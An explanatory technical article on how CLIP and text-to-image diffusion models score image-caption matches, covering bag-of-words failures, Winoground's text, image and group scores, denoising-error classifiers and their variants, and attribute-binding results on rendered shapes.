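# Compositional and relational understanding in diffusion-model matching scores

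## Matching a caption to an arrangement of objects

Image-text matching measures how well a caption describes an image. A program takes an image and a caption and returns a number, the matching score, which should be higher for a caption that fits than for one that does not. For example, a photograph of a red cube resting on a blue cube should score higher with "a red cube on a blue cube" than with "a blue cube on a red cube". The two captions contain the same words and differ only in the arrangement they describe. Compositional understanding is sensitivity to how objects, properties and relations combine, and not only to which of them are present. A hard negative is a wrong caption or image that differs from the right one in a single detail, as "a blue cube on a red cube" does here.

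The difference matters in practice when the caption is an instruction. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number, its reward. Instead of programming the reward by hand, one can write the goal as a sentence and compute how well it matches the camera image. Suppose a robot arm has to put the red cube on the blue one. A score that responds only to the presence of two cubes and two colours is the same for the correct stack, the reversed stack and two cubes lying side by side. It already had that value before the arm moved, so training on it does not teach the arm to stack the cubes.

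### Two kinds of model

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders. One receives only the image and the other only the caption, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The matching score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. Training compares every image in a batch with every caption in it, then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher than the mismatched ones. The image encoder has to fit everything CLIP can use about a scene into one vector, without access to the caption.

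A text-to-image diffusion model, such as those of the Stable Diffusion series, is trained on images with captions. Training adds random noise to an image, from a trace to enough to hide nearly all of it, and the network has to predict the noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the caption. To score a caption for an existing image, one adds noise to the image and measures how well the model predicts that noise given the caption (the next section gives the formula). For example, at a middling noise level, an image of a red cube on a blue cube might look like two blurred blocks of uncertain colour, one above the other. If the network has learned what "on" means, the caption "a red cube on a blue cube" should lead it to expect red in the upper block, and so to predict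 the noise better than it would with the colours exchanged.

A diffusion model might be expected to do better than CLIP here because it processes the caption together with the parts of the image, with no single summary vector in between. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) adds that training on every pixel may leave a model less room for shortcuts than CLIP's training does. Both arguments need testing, and many diffusion models themselves rely on CLIP's text encoder to process captions. The newer Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use T5, an encoder trained only on text. Yet *ORCA* (Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models with both encoders still put attributes on the wrong objects, invert spatial relations and generate the wrong number of objects.

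### Captions as bags of words

The doubts about contrastive models go back largely to *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which found that CLIP and several related models often treat a caption as an unordered collection of words. One experiment used retrieval, the standard test in which a model has to find the right caption for an image in a large collection, or the right image for a caption. Most models did nearly as well when the researchers shuffled the words of every caption, or when they cut the images into nine patches and rearranged them.

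The proposed explanation is the way CLIP is trained. A batch that contains a picture of a red cube on a blue cube will rarely also contain one of a blue cube on a red cube. The other pictures will show things like dogs, kitchens and beaches, so the words "red", "blue" and "cube" are enough to find the right match. A model that ignores word order can therefore reach a low training error, and nothing in the procedure rewards it for learning more. The shuffling experiments show only that retrieval does not require word order, not that CLIP never learned it. Calling CLIP a "bag of words" model is also somewhat too strong, because when given a caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP chose the intact one 46% of the time on one dataset, where guessing gives 20%.

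The remedy Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried supports their account. They trained CLIP further, adding captions with swapped words and very similar images to every batch as hard negatives. Its accuracy at choosing between "X relation Y" and "Y relation X" rose from 63% to 81%, where guessing gives 50%.

Later work changed the explanation for these matching errors. A low score for the right caption could mean that the encoders don't record which colour belongs to which object (attribute binding), or that they record it but the comparison of the image and caption vectors doesn't use it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested which explanation was right. It first reproduced the failure on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured shapes. When CLIP had to match an image to one of two captions that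 differed only in which shape had which colour, it chose correctly 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Koishigarina and colleagues then examined each encoder separately. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the object's colour from the encoder's output vector. With eight possible colours, guessing would give 12%. On combinations of colour and shape absent from the probes' training data, the probes reached 96% for image vectors and 100% for text vectors. As a control, the researchers trained encoders from scratch to register which attributes were present without tying them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The 85% makes the perfect text score weaker evidence that the text encoder ties colours to objects, since most of the answer was readable even without training to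 do so. The gap is wider for images. A second experiment also suggests that the image encoder retains this information. A linear classifier could tell whether a crowd of green spheres and red cubes contained one red sphere, with accuracy above 80% for up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own comparison with captions stayed at chance.

If both vectors hold the information and only their comparison loses it, a small correction before the comparison should help. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text vector by a single learned matrix before comparing it with the image vector, without changing either encoder. Accuracy on unseen CLEVR scenes rose from 58% to 95%. The gains on photographs were smaller, and the corrected model became slightly worse at recognising single objects.

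Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, had already suspected the fusion of image and text more than the understanding of language. More recent attempts to fix the problem also change how image and text are compared. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) matches individual words with individual image patches, though this alone is insufficient because the word "red" may still match patches of the wrong object. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that CLIP text vectors for single objects, such as "large red rubber sphere", retrieve the right attributes almost perfectly. Averaging the vectors of several objects into one query lowered the rate at which the right image appeared in the top ten results to 0.094, from 0.230 for ordinary CLIP. Averaging is cruder than anything CLIP's text encoder does to a whole sentence, so the drop illustrates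 the danger of combining several objects in a single vector but doesn't measure how much CLIP itself loses.

The correction only partly applies to the stacked cubes. Koishigarina and colleagues studied how colours are matched to shapes and treated spatial reasoning as outside their scope. On a spatial test, their matrix did no better than plain CLIP until they trained it on spatial examples. This evidence does not settle whether CLIP's image vector encodes which of two cubes is on top.

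### Two test formats and three scores

In the simpler test format, the model is given one image and several captions, and it passes if the correct caption gets the highest matching score. For an image of a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear, Jeong and colleagues offered the true caption and three others with "right of", "above" and "below". Guessing succeeds one time in four with four captions and one time in two with two. A model may pass without using the image, because a caption like "The horse is eating the grass" is more likely than "The grass is eating the horse" whatever the image shows.

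Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, closed that gap with two images and two captions. Their benchmark has 400 such sets, made by hand, in which both captions consist of the same words in a different order. (Not all of the sets isolate arrangement: Diwan and colleagues counted 171 that test it directly, while others turn on idioms, blurred details or general knowledge.) For the cubes, let I₁ show red on blue and I₂ blue on red, and let C₁ and C₂ be their captions. The model computes a matching score s for all four pairings, one pairing at a time, and three results follow:

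- The text score is 1 if the model finds the right caption for each image: s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₂, I₁) and s(C₂, I₂) > s(C₁, I₂).
- The image score is 1 if it finds the right image for each caption: s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₂) and s(C₂, I₂) > s(C₂, I₁).
- The group score is 1 if all four comparisons come out right.

A benchmark reports the percentage of sets that pass. Diwan and colleagues swap the names "text score" and "image score", which matters when comparing figures.

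If the four scores were random numbers, the chance of passing the text score would be ½ × ½, or 25%, because it requires two correct comparisons between separate pairs of numbers. The same is true of the image score. The group score requires both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones. Only one of the six possible choices for the top two scores meets this requirement, so the chance is 1/6, or about 17%.

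A model that ignores the relation does much worse than this. It treats I₁ and I₂ as having the same contents, a red cube and a blue cube. If it were a perfect bag of words, it would score C₁ and C₂ exactly the same, and a tie counts as a failure. Real models nearly always favor one caption slightly, perhaps because its wording is more common. Suppose C₁ gets 0.31 and C₂ gets 0.30 on the first image. Because the model ignores the relation, the second image gives the same scores. The model therefore chooses C₁ both times, which is right for the first image and wrong for the second. Half of its choices are correct, but its text score is 0.

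The same point can be put more generally by splitting the matching score into three parts:

s(C, I) = a(I) + b(C) + r(C, I)

Here a(I) is the part of the matching score that depends only on the image, b(C) is the part that depends only on the caption, and r(C, I) is the part that depends on whether the two fit. In the text score, a(I) cancels because each comparison keeps the image fixed, but b(C) does not. If b(C₁) is larger than b(C₂), then on the second image r must be higher for the right caption by more than that difference. In the image score, b(C) cancels instead, and an image that scores high with any caption can win both comparisons. A model may therefore be slightly sensitive to the relation and still score close to 0, because the differences in a(I) or b(C) are larger.

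*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports Winoground scores for CLIP of 31% for text, 11% for image and 9% for group, the last two well under chance. On the location task of EQBench, which also uses two images and two captions, Jeong and colleagues measured text scores of 5% for Stable Diffusion 3 medium and 0% for FLUX, though only on a subset of the benchmark. Guessing would score 25%, so text scores this low suggest that the models tend to score the same caption higher whichever image they are given.

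Of the three scores, the image score is closest to what a reward has to do, because the prompt stays fixed while the scene changes and the right scene has to score higher. Jeong and colleagues, like much of the literature on diffusion models as matchers, mainly measure how well a model chooses a caption for a given image. A good result there does not automatically carry over to rewards, because the term a(I) cancels in their comparisons but is present in every reward.

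### Four skills

Most of the tests concern one of four skills, each with its own kind of hard negative.

| Skill | Right caption | Wrong caption | Pair from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | an orange square and a blue triangle | a blue square and an orange triangle | Koishigarina and colleagues |
| Spatial relations | the dog is behind the tree | the tree is behind the dog | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
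| Counting | there are three people and two windows | there are two people and three windows | Thrush and colleagues |
| Who does what to whom | the horse is eating the grass | the grass is eating the horse | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |

The cube example tests spatial relations, but it also requires some attribute binding. The cubes differ only in colour, so a model that registers "one cube above another, something red, something blue" still cannot tell which cube is on top.

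In each of the table's four pairs, the two captions contain the same words in a different order. Many benchmarks instead replace a word, such as "left" with "right" or "two" with "three", which makes them easier to pass without understanding how the words relate. A model that treats captions as bags of words could learn to associate the word "three" with certain pictures and pick the right caption for an image of three apples. It would still fail on the pair about people and windows, because both captions contain both numbers.

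## How denoising error becomes a matching score

A diffusion model's matching score begins with a noisy copy of the image. Stable Diffusion does not add the noise to the pixels themselves. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses a 512 × 512 colour picture (about 786,000 numbers) into a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers at each, or 16,384 in all. If x is this compressed image, the noisy copy is

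x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is the noise, which has a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 for each of the 16,384 entries. The timestep t runs from 1 to 1,000, and each t has a fixed value ᾱ_t, which falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, the noisy copy is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise.

The network receives the noisy copy, the timestep and a caption C, and predicts the noise. If ε_θ(x_t, t, C) is its prediction (θ stands for the network's trained weights), the denoising error is

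‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, C)‖²

The denoising error is the sum of the squared differences between the true and predicted noise over all 16,384 numbers. Programs usually divide this sum by 16,384 to get an average. A network that always predicted zero would then have an error of about 1, because the noise has variance 1. The error is much larger at low timesteps than at high ones. At a high t the noisy copy is nearly all noise, so the noise is easy to predict, while at a low t the network has to separate a trace of noise from the image's fine texture.

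### From error to probability

The reason to treat a low error as evidence for a caption comes from probability. For each caption C, a text-to-image model defines a probability distribution over images, p(x | C). A picture of a red cube on a blue cube should be more probable under "a red cube on a blue cube" than under "a blue cube on a red cube". This probability can't be computed directly, because the model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The same image can arise along countless paths of noisy intermediate versions, and p(x | C) is the sum over all of them.

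Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, therefore start from a lower bound that one can compute. It rests on the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For a diffusion model the bound takes this form:

log p(x | C) ≥ −𝔼[ Σ_t w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, C)‖² − log p(x | x₁, C) ] + constant

𝔼 means the average over random noise, the sum runs over timesteps 2 to 1,000, and the timestep weighting w_t is a fixed number for each timestep that sets how much the error at that noise level counts. The constant does not depend on the caption. The term with x₁ covers the last small step from a nearly clean image to a clean one.

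Li and colleagues simplified this twice. They dropped the term for the last step, which is small beside a sum over a thousand timesteps, and they set every weight to 1, because Stable Diffusion's training also weights all timesteps equally. If E(C, x) is the denoising error averaged over random timesteps and noise, what remains is

log p(x | C) ≈ −E(C, x) + constant

With equal weights this is no longer a true lower bound, so the theory motivates the score but doesn't guarantee that it ranks captions correctly. Li and colleagues tested the choice on a diffusion model trained to generate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Equal weights gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the exact bound. Even an exact bound could rank two captions wrongly, since it may be further below the true value for one caption than for the other.

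The last step turns the probability of the image given the caption into the probability of the caption given the image. Bayes' rule does this:

P(C_i | x) = P(C_i) · p(x | C_i) / Σ_j P(C_j) · p(x | C_j)

P(C_i) is the prior, the probability of the caption before anyone looks at the image. Li and colleagues gave every caption on the list the same prior, as did Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. Equal priors cancel, which leaves

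P(C_i | x) ≈ exp(−E(C_i, x)) / Σ_j exp(−E(C_j, x))

The most probable caption is then the one with the lowest average denoising error. The diffusion classifier selects this caption using the matching score s(C, I) = −E(C, x).

Equal priors help with hard negatives because a realistic prior would favour the more common caption of a pair whatever the image, whereas with equal priors the choice should depend only on the image. If the probabilities were exact, neither caption could score higher on every image, because each caption's probabilities over all images sum to 1. A trained network only approximates these probabilities, which makes possible the very low text scores that Jeong and colleagues measured on EQBench.

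### The same noise for every caption

To estimate E(C, x), one draws a timestep and some noise, records the error, and repeats this many times. Li and colleagues arranged the work as follows:

1. Draw a random timestep t and a random noise pattern ε, and mix the noise into the image to get x_t.
2. Give the network this one noisy copy with each caption in turn, and record the denoising error for each.
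3. Repeat both steps a set number of times, then average the errors for each caption.
4. Drop the captions with the highest averages and return to step 1 with the others, until only one is left.

The important detail is in step 2, where every caption gets the same noisy copy. Suppose the image shows a red cube on a blue cube, the wrong caption reverses the colours, and three draws give these errors per number (the figures are invented for illustration):

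| Draw | Right caption | Wrong caption | Wrong minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 0.210 | 0.214 | 0.004 |
| Middling noise | 0.480 | 0.479 | −0.001 |
| Light noise | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.009 |
| Mean | 0.503 | 0.507 | 0.004 |

The right caption's overall error is lower by 0.004, although its error is higher on the second draw. The errors in each column range from about 0.2 to 0.8, but the two columns differ by no more than 0.01 on any draw. Both captions are tested with the same noise, so whatever makes a draw easy or hard affects them equally and cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

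With separate random draws for each caption, this would not happen. The errors in a column have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the difference between two averages of three independent draws would have a standard error of about 0.25, roughly sixty times the difference we want to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.002, half that difference, would take about 47,000 independent draws per caption. Seven shared draws would be enough, because the paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.005.

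The example somewhat exaggerates the benefit of sharing noise, because most of the spread comes from the three noise levels, and both captions could use the same levels with different noise. Li and colleagues found that sharing only the levels would not be enough. They plotted the error for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog under the captions "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", using four different noise patterns. The error varied widely between patterns, but the difference between the captions varied much less. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Clark and Jaini found that sharing the noise reduced the number of draws they needed by a factor of roughly 100.

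Differences this small can also be lost to rounding. These networks usually run with 16-bit numbers, which are accurate only to about 0.0005 near 0.5, so two captions whose errors differ by less than that can come out exactly tied. Jeong and colleagues had to convert the errors to 32-bit numbers to avoid such ties.

If one puts the two averages from the example into Bayes' rule, the right caption gets a probability of 50.1%. But the formula uses the squared error summed over all 16,384 numbers, which makes the difference about 66 and the probability practically 100%. The captions rank in the same order either way, so the choice of caption doesn't change, but neither percentage is a sensible measure of confidence.

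The matching score can also use absolute error instead of squared error. When Li and colleagues made this change, accuracy improved on about half of their classification datasets, though they could not explain why. Their main results use whichever error worked better on each dataset, which probably overstates the method's accuracy a little.

### Dropping captions early, and the cost per image

Every draw requires one run of the network per caption, so scoring a long list of captions takes a lot of compute. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues treated the 1,000 class names as captions and gave each 50 draws. They kept the 500 with the lowest average error and continued to a total of 100 draws each, then kept the best 50 and continued to 500, then kept the best 10 and continued to 1,000. This took 100,000 runs of the network per image, instead of the million needed to give every class 1,000 draws.

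After each draw, Clark and Jaini compared every remaining caption with the current leader using a paired t-test, which measures how large the average difference is relative to its random variation. They dropped a caption if a difference that large would arise by chance with a probability below 0.002, but never before the 20th draw. In the cube example, three draws give a probability of about 0.30, so both captions would stay. Some twenty draws with the same average and spread would roughly reach the threshold. A strict threshold is sensible because the errors do not fully meet the assumptions of a t-test, and testing after every draw raises the risk of dropping the right caption. Dropping captions this way reduced the computation on CIFAR-100 by a further factor of 8 to 10.

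On an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020, Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify one photograph from a set of cat and dog breeds, 30 seconds for one from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and about 1,000 seconds for one from ImageNet. That is roughly 100 runs of the network per second. CLIP needs far less computation because it encodes the image once and can store the caption vectors. Clark and Jaini concluded that their method was too slow to be a practical classifier and valued it mainly as a way to study what diffusion models learn.

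Tests of compositional understanding use much shorter lists of captions. Li and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps for each of the four image-caption pairings in a Winoground set, so each set takes 4,000 runs, or about 40 seconds at the same speed. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) used 50 timesteps, so an image with two captions takes 100 runs, or about one second. Jeong and colleagues used 30 timesteps, so an image with four captions takes 120 runs. Each run takes longer with Stable Diffusion 3 medium because its network is larger.

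Fewer draws also make the score less reliable. When Jeong and colleagues increased the number of timesteps from 30 to 100, Stable Diffusion 3 medium improved from 93% to 98% on one of their colour tasks. Some of the errors in their main results may therefore come from sampling rather than a lack of understanding.

### Models that do not predict the noise

Some diffusion models predict something other than the noise, and the score then needs a small conversion. Stable Diffusion 3 is a rectified-flow model, which mixes image and noise along a straight line:

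z_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

The timestep now runs from 0 for the clean image to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity, ε − x, which is the direction from the image to the noise. Since ε = z_t + (1 − t)(ε − x), multiplying the predicted velocity by (1 − t) and adding the noisy image z_t gives a prediction of the noise. For example, if one entry of the image is 2, its noise is 1 and t is 0.25, the noisy entry is 1.75 and the true velocity is −1. The formula then gives 1.75 − 0.75 = 1, which is the true noise.

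After this conversion, Jeong and colleagues could use Stable Diffusion 3 medium as a diffusion classifier, just like the older models. The noise draws and the averaging stay the same, but the timestep weighting needs care. By the same formula, the squared velocity error equals the squared noise error divided by (1 − t)². This multiplies the squared error by 100 at t = 0.9, but only by about 1.2 at t = 0.1. Two programs that weight all timesteps equally can therefore rank captions differently if one compares velocities and the other compares noise.

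Jeong and colleagues weighted the noise errors equally when comparing them. When they used the weighting from Stable Diffusion 3's training instead, accuracy on images from other diffusion models never rose above 11%. This result fits poorly with the argument, supported by Li and colleagues' results on older models, that the training weights are also the right ones for scoring.

Clark and Jaini used another variant for Imagen, the Google model they tested alongside Stable Diffusion. They measured the squared error in predicting the clean image, which differs from the denoising error only by a factor that depends on the timestep. They multiplied the clean-image error by exp(−7t), with t between 0 and 1, a weighting they chose by hand to resemble one they had learned on CIFAR-100.

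### One caption and several images

The comparisons so far keep the image fixed and choose among captions. Choosing among images for a single caption is harder. In *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) tried the obvious approach of picking the image with the lowest denoising error for the caption. It did no better than guessing on any of their image-retrieval tasks, even though the same model was good at choosing captions.

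Denoising error depends mostly on the image. Smooth, familiar pictures are easy to denoise with any caption, and crowded or unusual ones are hard. Suppose the caption is "a red cube on a blue cube". The correct image shows that stack on a cluttered table and has an average error of 0.52. The wrong image shows the stack reversed on a bare table and has an average error of 0.30. Choosing the image with the lower error gives the wrong one, but only because it contains less to predict.

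Krojer and colleagues corrected for this by also measuring the unconditional error, which is the denoising error with an empty caption. Stable Diffusion can denoise without a caption because its training leaves out the caption for some of the images. The corrected score, which they call DiffusionITM (for image-text matching), is the amount by which the caption reduces the error:

s(C, I) = E(∅, x) − E(C, x)

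Here ∅ is the empty caption. Suppose the unconditional error is 0.56 for the cluttered scene and 0.31 for the bare one. The caption then reduces the error by 0.04 in the cluttered scene and by 0.01 in the bare one, so the corrected score correctly matches the caption to the cluttered scene.

The correction uses the same noise draws with and without the caption, for the same reason that all the captions being compared share them. It adds one run of the network per draw, which doubles the computation for one image and one caption but adds relatively little when there are many captions to compare. It does not affect the choice between captions for a fixed image, because it subtracts the same unconditional error from every caption's error. A model's text score on Winoground therefore stays the same, while its image and group scores can change.

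The unconditional error estimates a(I), the part of the matching score that depends only on the image. I doubt that subtracting it removes the image's influence entirely. In the cube example, the cluttered scene starts with an error of 0.56 and the bare table with 0.31, so a caption that names some of the contents has more error to remove in the cluttered scene. Suppose the bare table had the correct stack and the cluttered scene had the reversed one. If the caption lowered the error from 0.31 to 0.29 on the bare table and from 0.56 to 0.52 in the cluttered scene, the corrected score would choose the wrong scene. This could happen because both pictures contain the two cubes and two colours that the caption mentions, and naming them may reduce the error more when the starting error is larger.

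Classifier-free guidance, a technique for generating images, exaggerates the difference between these same two predictions, with and without the caption, so that the image follows the caption more closely. Jeong and colleagues report that guidance did not generally help with scoring, which agrees with earlier work.

### The corrected score as information

The correction also has a reading in information theory. The pointwise mutual information between an image and a caption is

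i(x; C) = log p(x | C) − log p(x)

*DiffusionPID* (2024) describes pointwise mutual information as how much the prompt raises the probability of the image compared with having no prompt. If a caption makes an image eight times as probable, the value is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If the caption makes the image less probable, the value is negative.

Pointwise mutual information is the right quantity for comparing images against a fixed caption. By Bayes' rule, it equals log P(C | x) − log P(C), where P(C) is the same for every image, so the image with the highest value is the one for which the caption is most probable. The raw error estimates only log p(x | C), which favours images that are probable under any caption.

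Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show that the link between denoising error and probability can be exact, with no lower bound:

−log p(x | C) = ½ ∫ 𝔼‖ε − ε̂_α(x_α, C)‖² dα + constant

Here α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the image, and ε̂_α is the best possible noise prediction at that noise level. Subtracting the same formula without a caption removes the constant and gives the pointwise mutual information as a difference between two denoising errors, added up over all noise levels. This is DiffusionITM's score with a different timestep weighting, since equal steps in t are not equal steps in α.

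The equation is exact only for a perfect denoiser. Real networks make errors both with and without the caption, and the two errors enter the equation with opposite signs. Kong and colleagues point out that the estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

They also derive a second estimate that doesn't contain the true noise at all. It measures the squared distance between the two predictions:

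i°(x; C) = ½ ∫ 𝔼‖ε̂_α(x_α) − ε̂_α(x_α, C)‖² dα

For a perfect denoiser, both estimates have the same average over matching images and captions. The second varies less from draw to draw because its comparison no longer includes the random noise, and Kong and colleagues generally found it more useful. Stable Diffusion 2.1 did better with this score than with DiffusionITM's on all four parts of ARO, the word-swap benchmark of Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

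I find this result a little puzzling, because the second estimate measures only how much a caption changes the prediction, not whether it improves it. Suppose the true noise is a single number, 1.0, and the network predicts 0.6 without a caption, 0.8 with the right caption and 0.2 with the wrong one. The reduction in squared error is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 for the right caption and 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48 for the wrong one, so the first estimate chooses correctly. The second estimate, the squared distance from the prediction without a caption, is 0.04 for the right caption and 0.16 for the wrong one, so it chooses the wrong caption. The second estimate may work on ARO because many of the wrong captions in that benchmark are odd sentences, such as "the shirt is wearing the man", which might influence the network less than ordinary ones do. If so, its advantage may not carry over to a sensible but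 false caption like "a blue cube on a red cube".

### Scores from attention

*Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (He, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, describes Discffusion, a method that also uses a diffusion model to match images and captions, but with cross-attention instead of the denoising error. Cross-attention is the part of the network through which the caption influences the image. At each position in the image, the network computes a weight for every word in the caption, which determines how much that word contributes there. High weights for the word "cube" where the picture shows a cube suggest a match.

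Discffusion combines these weights into one score with LogSumExp, log(e^a₁ + e^a₂ + …), a smooth version of the maximum. For the values 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1 it gives about 2.26, while the average is 0.73. A strong match in one region therefore counts for much more than weak matches elsewhere. Discffusion also adapts the model to matching tasks with further training. In the paper's tests, it then beats the other methods tested on Winoground, including the diffusion classifier.

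Attention has some disadvantages as a score. It requires access to the inside of the network, and Kong and colleagues note that a network can attend to a word without the word affecting the output. For the stacked cubes, "red", "blue" and "cube" could also each match a region whichever cube is on top.

Jeong and colleagues compared Discffusion with the diffusion classifier without further training, using images that each model had generated. Discffusion did much worse than the classifier with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about equally well with versions 2.0 and 3 medium. Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention layers, so they took the attention weights from layers that process text and image together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Discffusion, since its main strength is supposed to be learning from examples, but it gives little reason to prefer attention to denoising error when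 no examples are available.

### How the main studies differ

Much of the evidence on the four skills comes from five studies, which differ in ways that affect how one should read their results.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the OpenCLIP model ViT-H/14 (a large open reproduction of CLIP) use the same text encoder. Li et al. and Fathi et al. both compare these models, so a difference in the models' results cannot come from the text encoder. Fathi et al. say that this isolates the effect of the scoring method. That seems too strong to me, because the models also have different image networks and training data.

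Clark and Jaini compared Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the largest public CLIP model. They acknowledge that Imagen's text encoder, T5, may explain part of its advantage. Imagen first generates a 64 × 64 picture, then enlarges it with two further networks. Clark and Jaini used only the first network, because the other two rely so heavily on the small picture that the caption hardly affects their predictions. To test attribute binding, they rendered CLEVR-style scenes with two objects of different shapes and had the models choose between two captions, with 1,000 examples per task.

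Krojer and colleagues assembled GDBench, which has seven matching tasks and a test for social bias. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 109,000 captioned photographs, some of them paired with hard negatives. This training lowers the denoising error for correct captions and raises it for wrong ones. They capped how much the network could gain from raising the error for wrong captions, because it could otherwise do so indefinitely by predicting nonsense.

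Jeong and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing three diffusion models and five versions of CLIP on ten benchmarks, which they divided into 33 tasks. They also built Self-Bench, a set of images generated by the diffusion models themselves. Fathi and colleagues focused on systematic errors. They used DALL-E 3 to generate images of fruit in unnatural colours, and added pairs of objects that differ in attributes such as shape and material. For these attribute tests they sampled only timesteps from 800 to 999, where the noise is heavy, so these results are not directly comparable with those of studies that average over all noise levels.

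| Study | Diffusion models | Text encoders | Contrastive baselines | Noise draws | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | OpenCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14; OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 1,000 per pairing on Winoground; up to 1,000 per class, with pruning, elsewhere | Winoground; eight classification sets |
| Clark and Jaini | Imagen; Stable Diffusion 1.4 | T5; CLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20 to 2,000 per caption, with pruning | Rendered two-object scenes; 13 classification sets; a shape and texture test |
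| Krojer and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | CLIP; OpenCLIP | CLIP | Each draw scored with and without the caption | GDBench |
| Jeong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 medium | CLIP; OpenCLIP; CLIP-type encoders with T5 | Three CLIP and two OpenCLIP models | 30 per caption | Ten benchmarks; Self-Bench |
| Fathi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 50 per caption | New attribute sets; ComCo (scenes with objects of different sizes); ImageNet-B (photographs with altered backgrounds) |

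## Attribute binding

Attribute binding means identifying which property belongs to which object, while recognition only requires identifying which properties and objects are present. Given a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere, a model capable only of recognition will reject "a green cube and a blue sphere", because nothing in the picture is green. But it has no basis for preferring "a red cube and a blue sphere" to "a blue cube and a red sphere", since both captions name the same colours and shapes, all of which are present.

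A test of binding therefore needs a wrong caption made entirely of words that fit the scene. It also needs a control, in which the wrong caption names something absent from the scene. If a model fails the control, a poor result on binding is hard to interpret, because the model may not have recognised the colours or shapes.

### Imagen, Stable Diffusion and CLIP on rendered shapes

Clark and Jaini ran such tests in 2023 on their rendered scenes, always with two captions to choose from, so that guessing gives 50%. For a small yellow sphere with a large gray cube to its right, the captions look like this:

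| Task | Right caption | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| Control, shape | a sphere | a cylinder |
| Control, colour | a gray object | a red object |
| Binding, one object described | a yellow sphere | a gray sphere |
| Binding, both objects described | a small sphere and a large cube | a large sphere and a small cube |

The results below are percentages of correct choices. Each binding cell has three numbers. In the shape and colour row, the first is for captions that describe both objects, the second is for choosing the shape when the caption gives the colour, and the third is for choosing the colour when the caption gives the shape. The other rows follow the same order.

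| Task | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (control) | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Colour (control) | 96 | 85 | 94 |
| Shape and colour | 100 / 66 / 73 | 85 / 65 / 59 | 54 / 52 / 53 |
| Shape and size | 99 / 48 / 51 | 63 / 48 / 52 | 52 / 51 / 50 |
| Shape and position | 74 / 51 / 52 | 49 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 48 / 51 |
| Colour and size | 86 / 54 / 54 | 59 / 52 / 48 | 48 / 51 / 48 |
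| Colour and position | 72 / 49 / 49 | 53 / 51 / 49 | 49 / 50 / 49 |
| Size and position | 69 / 50 / 54 | 54 / 49 / 49 | 51 / 50 / 48 |

All three models passed the controls. Imagen's mistakes on them came mostly from confusing small cylinders with small cubes. Colour mistakes generally involved similar colours, such as when the wrong caption included blue and the scene contained a large cyan object.

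CLIP performed at chance on binding. With 1,000 examples per task, a score must reach about 54% to beat guessing at the threshold Clark and Jaini used (p < 0.01). CLIP's best result, 54% on shape and colour, is borderline, and its other 17 scores lie between 48% and 53%. Imagen scored well above chance whenever the captions described both objects. Stable Diffusion could bind shape to colour and, less well, size to shape or colour, but its scores involving position were at or near chance.

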